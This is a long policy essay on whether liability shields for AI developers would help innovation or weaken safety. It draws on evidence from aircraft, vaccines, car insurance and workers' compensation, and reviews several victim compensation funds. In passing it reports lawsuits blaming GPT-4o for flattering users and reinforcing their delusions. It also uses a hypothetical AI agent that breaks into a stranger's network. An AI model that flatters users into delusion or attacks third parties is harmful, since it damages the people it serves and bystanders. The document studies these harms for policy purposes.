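| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.25 |

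Nearly all the growth was in the first two rows. Finkelstein generally counts a trial of a combination vaccine once for each disease, so many of these trials were probably counted twice. Researchers were also working on a whooping-cough vaccine with milder side effects, which would have attracted investment anyway. Finkelstein thinks most of the investment the fund prompted was probably wasteful, because nearly all children were already getting these vaccines and three of the four were already very good. She estimates the waste at about $20 million a year per disease, far less than the benefit of keeping childhood vaccines available.

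Kim and colleagues separated the effects of the two policies and found no clear effect of the 1986 law on clinical trials. Medicare coverage was associated with about three more trials a year for each affected vaccine, and its effect on production was three to six times the liability shield's. The two policies cost different amounts, so this comparison does not prove that paying for vaccines is better value. The findings do suggest that the fund did more to keep existing vaccines on sale than to create new ones.

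### Evidence from other industries

Aircraft and vaccines are extreme cases, since both industries went to Congress because they were in trouble. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore 1993) compared a broader range of American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. At low and moderate costs, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research. At the average cost, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. The relationship turned negative only at very high costs.

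This pattern is plausible because a company that expects some lawsuits has a reason to pay engineers to design a safer product, but may give up the product if it expects the lawsuits to be ruinous. The relationship was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were responding to claims about bad design. But companies that do a lot of research may also sell newer and riskier products, which would attract more lawsuits, so some of the relationship could run the other way.

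*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a case where liability was clearly high enough to do harm. In the 1980s, a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants made partly from DuPont's Teflon. Many implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on its defense. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers at about the same time, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

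Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which faced no such shortage of materials. After 1990, implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' patenting did not change significantly, since implants were a tiny part of their business. Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The Act lets most suppliers of raw materials and parts get implant lawsuits against them dismissed early if their goods met the buyer's specifications and they did not make or sell the implant.

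A company that sells a general-purpose AI model could be in DuPont's position. If a hospital software firm pays $50,000 a year to use a model and one error could bring a $20 million lawsuit, the developer may well decide not to sell to medical customers. Patients would then lose a useful tool even though the developer's main business continued. The comparison is weaker on fault, because DuPont did not design the implants, while an AI developer decides how its model behaves and can often make it safer for medical use. The 1998 law is therefore a better precedent for protecting companies that supply chips or computing power than for protecting AI developers.

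### When full liability stops a worthwhile launch

Even if juries never made mistakes, full liability could stop a developer from launching a worthwhile product when much of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call such benefits spillovers.

Suppose launching a model would bring society $200 million in benefits and cause $60 million in expected harm, for a net gain of $140 million. The developer would keep $40 million of the benefits. Under full liability it would expect to lose $20 million, so it would launch only if it had immunity from lawsuits, in which case it would earn $40 million.

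A subsidy can also get the product launched, and unlike immunity, it leaves the developer with a reason to be careful. Suppose a $15 million safety measure would reduce the expected harm from $60 million to $35 million. The measure is worth buying because it prevents $25 million of harm. The table shows what happens if the government pays the developer $20 million to launch, leaving out the cost of raising taxes to fund the payment.

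| Rule | Developer's profit without the measure | Developer's profit with it | What the developer does | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $40 million | $25 million | Launches without the measure | $140 million |
| Full liability | −$20 million | −$10 million | Does not launch | $0 |
| Full liability and a $20 million subsidy | $0 | $10 million | Launches with the measure | $150 million |

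Immunity is itself a kind of poorly targeted subsidy. It saves this developer $60 million but would save the maker of a harmless model with the same benefits nothing. It can also lead developers to launch models that society would be better off without. If the model brought only $50 million in benefits, of which the developer kept $40 million, an immune developer would still launch it and society would lose $10 million.

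Subsidies are hard to set in practice. In principle the government should pay a developer for the benefits that other people receive, but nobody can measure these reliably before a launch. A flat $20 million would let the developer of the $50 million model break even, so it might launch too. Legislators may also prefer a shield because it doesn't appear in the budget. Targeted payments can work when officials know which products they want, as with vaccines. Medicare paid for particular shots with obvious benefits to the public, and Finkelstein estimates that each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led companies to spend about six cents more a year on research. Frontier AI is much harder to subsidize this way because one model has thousands of uses, some of them harmful.

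### What AI developers have changed so far

Lawsuits over chatbots have so far led to more redesigns than withdrawals. Character.AI added safety features in late 2024, after the mother in *Garcia* sued. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which amounted to withdrawing the product for teenagers but not for adults. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change.

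OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Parents can block their children's use during set hours, turn off some features and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began estimating users' ages so it could treat teenagers differently. It had planned to allow erotic conversations for adults in December 2025 but postponed this into 2026, saying it wanted to improve the age estimates first.

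In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Several plaintiffs had blamed the model for flattering users and reinforcing their delusions, but some other users were very attached to it. OpenAI said few people still chose it and newer models were better, which may well be true. Companies routinely retire old models, so the removal is weak evidence that the lawsuits forced a useful product off the market.

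Google's removal of its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, in late 2025 was a clearer withdrawal. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a sexual assault allegation against her, and a conservative activist had recently sued Google over false statements by its AI systems. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. The public lost only one way of using Gemma, because Google kept the model available to software developers.

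It is hard to tell how many of these changes the lawsuits caused. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month. Bad publicity would probably have led to some of the changes anyway. Still, age limits and distress warnings are the kind of response Weil hopes liability will produce. They most resemble what Viscusi and Moore found at moderate levels of liability, where companies improved their products instead of abandoning them.

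These cases cover only a small part of what a frontier developer could owe. Most involve individual users, many of them children, and a large developer can afford to settle such claims, though a small company might not survive even one. Long before anyone sues, the possibility of a $50 billion judgment could also affect whether a developer releases a model openly or sells it to biology laboratories. Outsiders would rarely learn of those decisions, because a company that shelves a product on its lawyers' advice has little reason to announce it.

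## Does lifting liability make products more dangerous?

The 1994 aircraft law helped production only a little, but it may have made flying safer. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that small aircraft became less likely to have an accident once nobody could sue their manufacturers. Supporters of liability shields can cite this result against the simple model of care, which predicts that a company spends less on safety when it no longer expects to pay for harm. However, the study measures the care taken by pilots and owners, not by manufacturers. Research on car drivers and employers suggests that safety declines when those best placed to prevent accidents stop paying for them.

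### How the 18-year cutoff works as an experiment

Lifting liability normally gives manufacturers less reason to build safe products. It also gives customers more reason to be careful, because they can no longer expect compensation. If accidents then rise or fall, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

The aircraft law makes it possible to separate the effect on manufacturers from the effect on users. A manufacturer finishes designing and building an aircraft at least 18 years before the law frees it from lawsuits over that aircraft. Lifting liability at that point can't make the design worse, so a sudden change in accidents must come mostly from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

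If two aircraft of the same model, one built in 1975 and the other in 1979, had both crashed in 1995, passengers in the newer one could have sued the manufacturer, but passengers in the older one generally could not. Helland and Tabarrok compared how accident rates changed after 1994 for these two groups of aircraft. They controlled for each aircraft's age, model, year of manufacture and type of owner, and for the general trend in accidents.

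In their 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok matched the federal register of more than 210,000 small aircraft to accident records for 1982 to 2003. Because only about 0.7% of aircraft had an accident in a typical year, they sampled 10,000 aircraft that had at least one accident and 10,000 that had none, then weighted the results to represent the whole fleet.

The working paper estimated the fall in that probability at about 11%. A second test, which used only the years after 1994 and compared aircraft before and after they turned 18, gave almost the same estimate. When Helland and Tabarrok ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no fall, which suggests that the result was not simply an effect of aircraft age. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 15%, but it could have been due to chance. Tabarrok's Marginal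 Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* gives the published estimate as 13.6%.

### What pilots and owners did differently

The right to sue may affect how owners behave even when their own lives are at risk, because most accidents in small aircraft kill nobody. Of the 1,778 accidents in the researchers' data for 1993, 339 were fatal. The rest led to injuries and repair bills, which owners may weigh against what it would take to avoid them.

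Suppose an extra inspection costs an owner $300 a year and prevents $400 a year in expected losses. An owner who expects to recover half of any loss from the manufacturer would save only $200 by inspecting, so skips the inspection. An owner who can't sue would save the full $400, so has the inspection done. But removing liability also gives the manufacturer less reason to take precautions. If the two split every loss, neither gets the full benefit of its own precautions, so both take too little care.

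The working paper found signs that owners responded in this way. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and flying at night fell by about two-thirds from an already low level. Night flights are more dangerous, since 28% of accidents at night are fatal, compared with 15% by day. These figures are rough because the survey behind them covered only two years after the law and reported averages for each model of aircraft.

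Other precautions were harder to study because the records described them only for aircraft that had crashed, and careless pilots crash more often. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In that group, pilots of aircraft past the cutoff had become more likely to wear seat belts, file a flight plan and have the aircraft inspected within the year before the accident.

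Accidents fell partly because aircraft were flown less. The study counts accidents per aircraft per year, not per hour in the air, so an aircraft left in its hangar lowers the rate without making flying any safer. If the idle aircraft would otherwise have had accidents at the average rate, the 5% fall in active use would account for nearly half of the working paper's 11% fall in accidents.

The effect on deaths is also uncertain. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and by almost 100%, which Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought too large. They estimated that the law saved 58 lives a year by assuming that deaths fell in line with all accidents, but their own figures for major accidents showed no such fall. The published version is more plausible. Tabarrok reports that both minor and major accidents without mechanical failure, which pilots can do most to prevent, declined notably.

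This evidence does not show whether shielded manufacturers build less safely. Every aircraft in the study that passed the cutoff was built when there was no federal time limit on suing its manufacturer. An aircraft delivered just after the law took effect did not turn 18 until August 2012, nine years after the data end. Even for new aircraft, the law only slightly weakens the manufacturer's incentive to build safely, because the first 18 years account for about four-fifths of the expected liability costs in the earlier example. A shield that protected an AI developer from the day of release would remove all of those costs.

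Helland and Tabarrok are cautious about applying their result elsewhere. They point out that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of safety information, so customers in other industries might not respond to a shield by taking more care.

### When liability keeps old products in use

Lawsuits can also reduce safety by raising the price of new products, so that people keep using old ones. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a collapse in sales of new small aircraft to rising liability costs. This left an older fleet, and the paper estimates that the fleet's greater age raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt aircraft, which have more accidents and more deaths.

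This is a stronger argument for a shield than the evidence on pilots, because it concerns the safety of the products themselves. But the estimate assumes that lawsuits caused the collapse in sales, and Tarry and Truitt attribute much of it to other causes. If lawsuits caused only half of the fall in sales, they caused very roughly half of the extra accidents. Rodriguez also cites a 30% drop in the accident rate between 1981 and 1994, so the ageing fleet probably slowed the improvement without reversing it. Part of the improvement may have come from manufacturers trying to avoid lawsuits, which Nelson and Drews' figure for the fleet's age would not include.

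### Drivers who pay less for the harm they cause

No-fault car insurance is a closer test of what happens when people no longer pay for injuring others. Each driver's own insurer covers that driver's injuries, and an injured person can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold, such as a set amount of medical bills. Massachusetts adopted the first such law in the United States in 1971, and by 1975 there were 16.

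*The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) compared all US states from 1968 to 1994 and found significantly higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault. An earlier version of the research, covering 1982 to 1994, estimated that no-fault raised fatality rates by 5.5% to 9.9%, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

That estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, the fatal accident rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in other states. The no-fault states also had less speeding, less drinking, fewer miles driven on dangerous rural roads and better emergency services. The researchers had to estimate how much each of these differences affected the fatal accident rate. They also allowed for the possibility that states with many accidents were more likely to adopt no-fault.

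States that adopted no-fault generally made insurance compulsory at the same time, and insured drivers may be less careful because an insurer will pay. To separate these effects, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. Using data from 1970 to 1998, it found that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to between 2,400 and 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. The increase was larger in states with tighter limits on lawsuits.

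The effect was smaller, and could have been chance, when the analysis covered only the four years around each law's adoption. Earlier researchers had disagreed. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two other teams found no significant effect. A rise in deaths is also slightly puzzling, since no-fault laws mainly block claims for minor injuries and usually leave a bereaved family free to sue. The most likely explanation is that drivers who worry less about minor crashes also have serious ones more often.

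No-fault laws probably led to some additional deaths, but the number is very uncertain. The comparison with AI developers is also imperfect. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful under any law because they may die in a crash, whereas nobody at an AI company is in physical danger when its agent breaks into a stranger's network. However, AI developers have brands to protect and teams of safety engineers, which ordinary drivers do not.

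Cohen and Dehejia's results on car insurance are relevant to Trout's proposal to make developers buy insurance. Each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers was associated with 2% more road deaths, apparently because people who bought insurance only when the law required it became less careful. Yet compulsory insurance laws had no clear effect on total deaths, perhaps because drivers who stayed uninsured illegally took more care to avoid attention. To counter the loss of care among insured drivers, Cummins and his colleagues propose making premiums rise steeply for bad drivers. This is a form of experience rating, which Trout hopes insurers can also apply to AI.

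### Employers who pay for every injury

Workers' compensation took away most employees' right to sue their employers, yet it appears to have reduced deaths at work. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Viscusi and Moore (1989) combined a 1982 survey of workers with new federal data on fatal injuries and estimated that the death rate at work would be more than 20% higher without the program.

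The explanation is that employers pay for injuries through their insurance premiums, and a large employer's premium depends on its own injury record, a practice called experience rating. Small firms mostly pay the average rate for their industry. The economist John Ruser found that when states raised workers' compensation benefits, deaths fell least at small firms, as one would expect if experience rating led employers to improve safety.

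Viscusi and Moore compared workers' compensation with having no such program, so their estimate does not show that a fund prevents more deaths than lawsuits do. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) examines the actual change from lawsuits to workers' compensation. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced negligence suits against employers with automatic payments. Under the old rules, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was careless and then overcome several defenses. If a worker died, the family received about half a year's earnings on average. Under the new laws, families usually received between two and eight years' earnings. Employers no longer faced these lawsuits, but they paid far more for accidents.

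The results differed between industries. One study found that deaths from machinery fell, although a later reanalysis found a smaller effect that could have been chance. In coal mining, deaths rose by 28%. Fishback and Kantor think the difference depended on how cheaply employers could prevent accidents. A factory owner could put guards on blades, and a foreman could check on 60 workers in two hours, whereas visiting 60 miners might take all day. Miners were paid by the ton and worked alone, often in remote tunnels, so each had to decide whether to stop loading coal and prop up the roof. With better compensation available, more of them took the risk and kept loading, and mine owners found it cheaper to pay the claims than to hire enough supervisors.

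Coal deaths similarly rose by about 20% when states kept lawsuits but made them easier for workers to win. In both cases, the effect seems to have depended on which side paid for an accident, not on whether the money came from a court or a fund. This supports experience-rated funds for common AI injuries that developers can prevent, but not a flat tax like the vaccine program's.

### Vaccine safety since 1986

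The vaccine law is the closest precedent for shielding a product's design from liability, but its effect on safety is very hard to measure. When the compensation program began in 1988, every manufacturer of a covered vaccine gained protection at once, so there is no similar unprotected group to compare them with. The main federal system for reporting suspected vaccine reactions started only in 1990, so there are no comparable figures from before the shield. Anyone can file a report, whether or not the vaccine caused the illness, and the number of reports rises when doctors give more vaccines or when a scare is in the news. The number of compensation claims is also a poor measure of safety, because officials have added vaccines to the program and changed its injury table.

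Individual vaccines did become safer. In the 1990s American children switched to a whooping-cough vaccine with milder side effects, which regulators approved for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996. By 2000 an injected polio vaccine had replaced the oral one, whose weakened live virus had been paralysing about eight Americans a year. In 1999 federal monitoring linked Wyeth's new rotavirus vaccine to a rare bowel blockage in infants. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine after about a year on the market, even though the compensation program already covered it.

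These examples count against the fear that shielded manufacturers would never improve a design or give up a dangerous product. But they are weak evidence about whether lawsuits would have brought the improvements sooner. Japan had used the milder type of whooping-cough vaccine since 1981, and an improved injected polio vaccine was available in the United States from 1987, so American children waited many years for both. Yet families had been suing over the oral polio vaccine long before the shield, and it had stayed in use because it was easy to give and good at stopping the virus from spreading. Government scientists and advisers played a large part in all three changes. At most, vaccines show that safety can improve under a shield when there is an active regulator.

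### Who can best prevent harm from AI?

In economics, the "least-cost avoider" of an accident is the party that can prevent it most cheaply, and the law generally works best when that party pays for the harm. Tabarrok argues that pilots and owners were the least-cost avoiders of small-aircraft accidents. They decide when to fly, in what weather, and how much maintenance to do. The FAA also requires pilots to pass a review with an instructor every two years, so they understand the risks.

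Third parties can do little to prevent harm from AI. The hacked company in the agent case can keep its software up to date, but it can't choose which agents other businesses run or how developers train them. Suppose the developer could stop such break-ins by spending $2 million a year on monitoring, while getting the same protection from extra security would cost 50,000 companies $1,000 each, or $50 million in total. Shielding the developer from liability would leave prevention to the companies, many of which would not know they needed to act. People who might catch a disease in the epidemic case can do even less to protect themselves.

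The aircraft law reflects this difference by leaving injured people on the ground free to sue. An AI law that followed it closely would bar some claims by customers but allow claims by injured strangers. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done almost the reverse, barring the epidemic victims' claims but not a customer's small claim.

The case for a shield is stronger when the customer is a business. A company that deploys an agent chooses its passwords, decides which actions need a person's approval and can watch what it does. If the company expects the developer to pay for any mistake, it may give the agent too much access, much as an aircraft owner might skip an inspection. Protecting the developer from that customer's own claims could make the customer more careful. The RISE Act relies on similar reasoning for doctors and engineers.

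This argument is stronger when customers can supervise the system well. A doctor who reads an AI system's suggestion before acting on it is well placed to catch a mistake. A business whose agent takes thousands of steps overnight is less able to check them all, like the mine owner whose foreman couldn't visit every tunnel. The business may also get a new model every few months, so it lacks the decades of accident statistics that pilots have for many aircraft. The argument is weakest for chatbots used by the public, because people can use them without a licence, including minors like Adam Raine, who was 16.

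Tort law can often give both developers and customers a reason to take care without a liability shield. A court can make the customer pay if it was careless and the developer pay otherwise. The customer then has good reason to take reasonable precautions, because it owes nothing if it does, and the developer has reason to take care because it bears the remaining losses. This works only if courts can tell who was careless. The aircraft industry complained that they couldn't, and that complaint has some merit, since Beech spent heavily defending itself in lawsuits over crashes that investigators had not blamed on its designs. Good logs could make carelessness easier to identify in cases involving AI agents.

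Nelson and Drews' finding about old aircraft may also have a parallel in AI. If liability led developers to withhold a safer model or charge much more for it, customers might keep using an older one, or download an open model and remove its safeguards, which would be like flying a homebuilt aircraft. The effect would probably be weaker than in aviation, because models don't wear out and developers that run models on their own servers can move every customer to a safer version within days, though they can't do this for models that people have already downloaded.

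### What would restrain a shielded developer

Developers would still have reasons for caution without lawsuits, most obviously their reputation. If an epidemic linked to its model would reduce its market value by at least $30 billion, the developer in the earlier example would buy the $30 million safety measure even with complete immunity. A very large company might well expect a loss of that size. Customers and investors might also punish the developer even if the epidemic's victims could not prove causation in court.

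However, customers can punish a developer only if they learn that its system was involved. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and victims of smaller incidents may never find out. Customers also care most about failures that affect them. A business may be happy with an agent that finishes jobs quickly, even if it occasionally harms a stranger. Reputation is therefore likely to work best for large, public disasters and failures that customers notice, and worst for scattered harm to third parties such as Hugging Face.

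Aircraft and vaccine manufacturers also have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell their products. According to Rodriguez, the FAA checks the design of a new aircraft and how the company will manufacture it, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. As of late 2026, frontier AI developers in the United States do not need comparable approval. Each company decides when a model is safe enough to release, subject to state laws on safety plans and audits.

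| | Small aircraft | Childhood vaccines | Frontier AI models in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The FAA approves the design and certifies each aircraft | The FDA licenses each vaccine after clinical trials | Not required |
| Checks afterwards | An inspection every year, and every 100 hours if flown commercially | Records on every batch, and compulsory reports of listed reactions | In Illinois, yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |
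| Power to stop use | The FAA can ground an aircraft | The FDA can suspend a licence | A bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block unsafe models |

These differences make it risky to infer from aircraft or vaccines that shielded AI developers would remain careful. Even if lawsuits had stopped entirely in 1994, an aircraft manufacturer would still have had to convince the FAA that its next design was safe. A frontier AI developer with a similar shield would mainly make that judgment itself.

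Defenders can reply that audits would fill the gap, and that a slow approval agency might delay safer models as well as dangerous ones. The certifiers Ball proposes would come closest to playing the FAA's role. The audit requirements that states have enacted are much weaker. An inspector who finds a cracked wing can ground the aircraft, but an Illinois auditor who thinks a model is dangerous can only report on the developer's compliance.

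## Do compensation funds pay victims fairly and quickly?

If a law stops injured people from suing, they need some other way to get paid. Three federal funds have had very different results. The vaccine program compensates most recent claimants but usually takes two to three years. A separate program for COVID-19 vaccines has paid fewer than one in a hundred of the claims it has decided. The fund that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had unlimited taxpayer money and paid nearly every bereaved family within three years.

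### The vaccine program's record

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the health department, reviews petitions to the vaccine program. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026. By then, the program had decided 26,670 petitions since 1988 and compensated almost exactly half of them. It had paid out about $5.7 billion, including $650 million for lawyers.

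That overall success rate understates how well claimants do today. Thousands of the dismissals were autism claims, which special masters rejected after finding no good evidence that vaccines cause autism. The program has compensated 74% of the petitions that were filed between 2006 and 2024 and have been decided. That amounts to about two people for every million doses distributed. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives a rate of about 85% for cases decided between June 2024 and November 2025.

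Success rates vary widely by vaccine. Flu vaccines account for almost two-thirds of the decided petitions in the 2006–2024 group, and 86% of flu petitions succeeded, compared with only 25% of HPV petitions. About 60% of all awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

About 3,400 petitions are pending, more than 400 for each of the eight special masters. At the recent rate of about 1,300 decisions a year, deciding them all would take more than two and a half years, even if nobody filed another. The Congressional Research Service notes that new petitions rose by 62% in the decade to 2025, but Congress has not raised the limit on the number of special masters.

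The vaccine injury fund has plenty of money. It held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. It earned $169 million in interest that year, more than the $143 million it paid to petitioners. Yet its $250,000 limit for pain and suffering has not changed since 1986, while consumer prices have roughly tripled.

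### How a quick system became adversarial

In 1989, worried that the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program was already becoming too formal, Congress cut the time allowed for a decision from 365 days to 240. *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (Engstrom, 2015) found that the program met this deadline in fewer than 5% of cases. Petitions filed between 1999 and early 2014 took about five and a half years on average, whereas ordinary injury suits that ended in a judgment took about 26 months. The autism claims inflate the program's average, but even without them it was about three and a half years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

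Much of the trouble began with changes to the injury table. Before 1995, about three-quarters of petitioners claimed an injury on the table, and special masters decided those cases fairly quickly. In 1995 and 1997 the health secretary, relying largely on scientific reviews, removed the injuries that petitioners claimed most often. She added more injuries than she removed, but table claims still fell to 55% of the total by 1999 and about 2% after 2009. Petitioners whose injuries weren't on the table had to prove that a vaccine caused them, which is hard because unvaccinated children get the same illnesses.

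The government also contested more claims than Congress had expected, though it had little obvious reason to, since manufacturers were not parties and the fund had a surplus of $3.5 billion. In the mid-1990s, special masters complained that Justice Department lawyers were "over-litigating". The GAO found that when the government got more money for staff and experts, it challenged more claims, and petitioners then needed longer to prepare. Petitioners also needed lawyers. By August 1991, a fifth of them had tried to do without one, and the program had dismissed all their cases for lack of evidence.

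Results were inconsistent even with specialist judges. Engstrom cites a 1999 study of 786 claims in which petitioners won 33% of the time before one special master and 66% before another, although the program assigns most cases at random.

Lawyers also looked for ways around the program. Some argued that the preservative thimerosal was a contaminant rather than part of the vaccine, which would have let their clients go straight to court. Congress changed the law in 2002 to block this argument, then repealed the change the next year. Petitioners' right to withdraw after 240 days offered another route to court. They rarely used it before 2014, but a growing number now do, many to sue Merck over Gardasil. At least one petitioner has said that her lawyer encouraged her to withdraw when she wanted compensation from the program.

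Engstrom writes that she can only occasionally show the program doing worse than courts would with similar claims, and she does not conclude that lawsuits would be better. In the early 2000s, about 86% of the program's spending reached claimants, compared with about half in ordinary litigation. These figures support the conclusion that Reiss (2015) states in her title, *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*.

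The cost advantage has shrunk since then. Lawyers' fees and costs rose from 9% of payments in 2015 to 31% in 2025, according to HRSA figures that leave out the cost of running the program. The average award fell by about two-thirds over that period, to $138,000, as milder injuries became more common. A small claim can need almost as much legal work as a large one, so legal costs could take up a large share of payments in an AI fund that handled many small losses.

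### The program for COVID-19 vaccines

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects companies that supply vaccines, drugs and other products for public health emergencies. People can sue these companies only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. In exchange, the Act created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which under current law covers COVID-19 vaccines until the end of 2029.

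The electrician in the earlier example, whose flu shot injured his shoulder, would have done much worse if he had received a COVID-19 vaccine instead. He would have had one year from the injection to file a claim, rather than three years from the first symptom. COVID-19 vaccines have no injury table, so he would have had to prove causation with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". He would also have had to pay his own lawyer. Health department staff would have decided the claim without a hearing, and if they refused it, he could have asked the department to reconsider but could not have appealed to a court. Even if he had won, he would have received nothing for pain and suffering, which made up $75,000 of the $120,000 he was awarded for the flu shot injury.

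By 1 June 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The program had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible and paid 60.

| Result of decided COVID-19 claims | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant did not submit the medical records | 2,944 | 39.7% |
| Claimant missed the one-year deadline | 2,633 | 35.5% |
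| Claimant did not meet the standard of proof or had no covered injury | 1,457 | 19.7% |
| Program did not cover the product, or claimant did not specify one | 264 | 3.6% |
| Eligible for compensation | 109 | 1.5% |

Missing records and late filing account for three-quarters of these decisions. The older program avoids many of these problems by giving people more time to file and paying lawyers to collect the records. But these rules explain only part of the difference between the programs. Officials reviewed the medical evidence in 1,566 claims and found 7% of them eligible. If the late claims had succeeded at the same rate, dropping the deadline would have added only about 180 eligible claimants.

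The standard of proof, the missing injury table and the lack of negotiation probably matter more. The older program settles many doubtful cases, while officials in the COVID-19 program only accept or refuse claims. Some of the gap must also come from weaker claims in the COVID-19 program, since the older program's fee rules give lawyers some reason to turn hopeless cases away.

Faster decisions have not led to many more payments. GAO's *COVID-19* reports that by June 2024 the program had decided 25% of the claims it had ever received, including those over other emergency products, and had found 92 eligible. In the next two years it decided about 4,500 more claims but found only 57 more eligible. Most payments were also small, with 74% under $10,000, according to KFF.

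### The September 11 fund

Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that limited each airline's liability for them to the amount of its insurance. The same law created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF). Applicants gave up the right to sue the airlines. Taxpayers paid for the fund, and Congress set no limit on its spending.

About 97% of the families of people killed in the September 11 attacks chose to claim from the original September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which paid about $7 billion in total. The 2,880 awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged about $2.1 million. The fund also paid 2,680 injured people an average of about $400,000 each.

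Kenneth Feinberg, the special master who ran the fund, first estimated what each victim would have earned, generally ignoring annual income above about $231,000. For each death he added $250,000 for the victim's suffering and $100,000 each for a spouse and any dependents, then subtracted life insurance, pensions and similar payments. Suppose a victim with a spouse and two children would have earned another $1.5 million. The fund would have calculated the family's loss as $2.05 million, subtracted the $400,000 they received in life insurance, and paid them $1.65 million.

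This formula gave more to the families of high earners and less to families whose relatives had bought life insurance. Feinberg later argued that every family should have received the same amount.

The cap on the airlines' liability made suing less attractive, which weakens the fund's popularity as evidence of fairness. Families who sued had to share the airlines' insurance with other claimants, including property owners, and wait much longer for payment. The last wrongful death suit against an airline settled in 2011.

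Kenneth Feinberg's decisions for the September 11 fund were final, with no appeal to a court, so the lack of court review can't by itself explain why the COVID-19 program pays so few people. Feinberg had unlimited money, and nobody doubted what had killed the victims. He also offered families hearings, and volunteer lawyers represented many of them.

Illnesses from the World Trade Center dust were harder to compensate. Many rescue workers fell ill after the original fund had closed, so Congress reopened it in 2011 with $2.775 billion and added $4.6 billion in 2015. This was still not enough, and in February 2019 the fund announced that it would cut payments by 50% for pending claims and 70% for later ones. That July, Congress replaced the limit with open-ended funding, which let the fund restore the money it had cut. The fund was still deciding injury and death claims in November 2025, according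 to VCF (2025).

| | Vaccine program | COVID-19 claims | Original September 11 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to file | Three years from the first symptom of an injury | One year from receiving the product | About two years |
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court | One special master, with no appeal to a court |
| Proof of causation | Presumed for injuries on the table; otherwise more likely than not | Strong scientific evidence | Rarely in dispute for deaths |
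| Source of money | Tax of 75 cents a dose | Yearly appropriations by Congress | Unlimited federal money |
| Lawyers' fees | Program pays, usually even if the claim fails | Claimant pays | Claimant paid, though many lawyers volunteered |

### The 2026 dispute over vaccine compensation

In February 2026, Republican senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced a bill to end the protection that the 40-year-old vaccine law gives manufacturers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026). Public health experts told the paper that this could severely reduce the supply of vaccines. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Paul Gosar of Arizona introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* with 28 initial cosponsors.

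The U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026) would let injured people sue without going through the program first. They could pursue a petition and a lawsuit at the same time, but accepting money from one would end the other. The bill would repeal the rule on unavoidable side effects, which would again allow the design-defect claims that *Bruesewitz* barred. It would also remove COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act's protection.

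Manufacturers would be worse off in one respect than they were before 1986, because they would face lawsuits while still paying the 75-cent tax that finances the fund. The bill also makes no exception for doses already sold. If state deadlines allowed, people could sue over vaccines that manufacturers had priced assuming they were protected from lawsuits.

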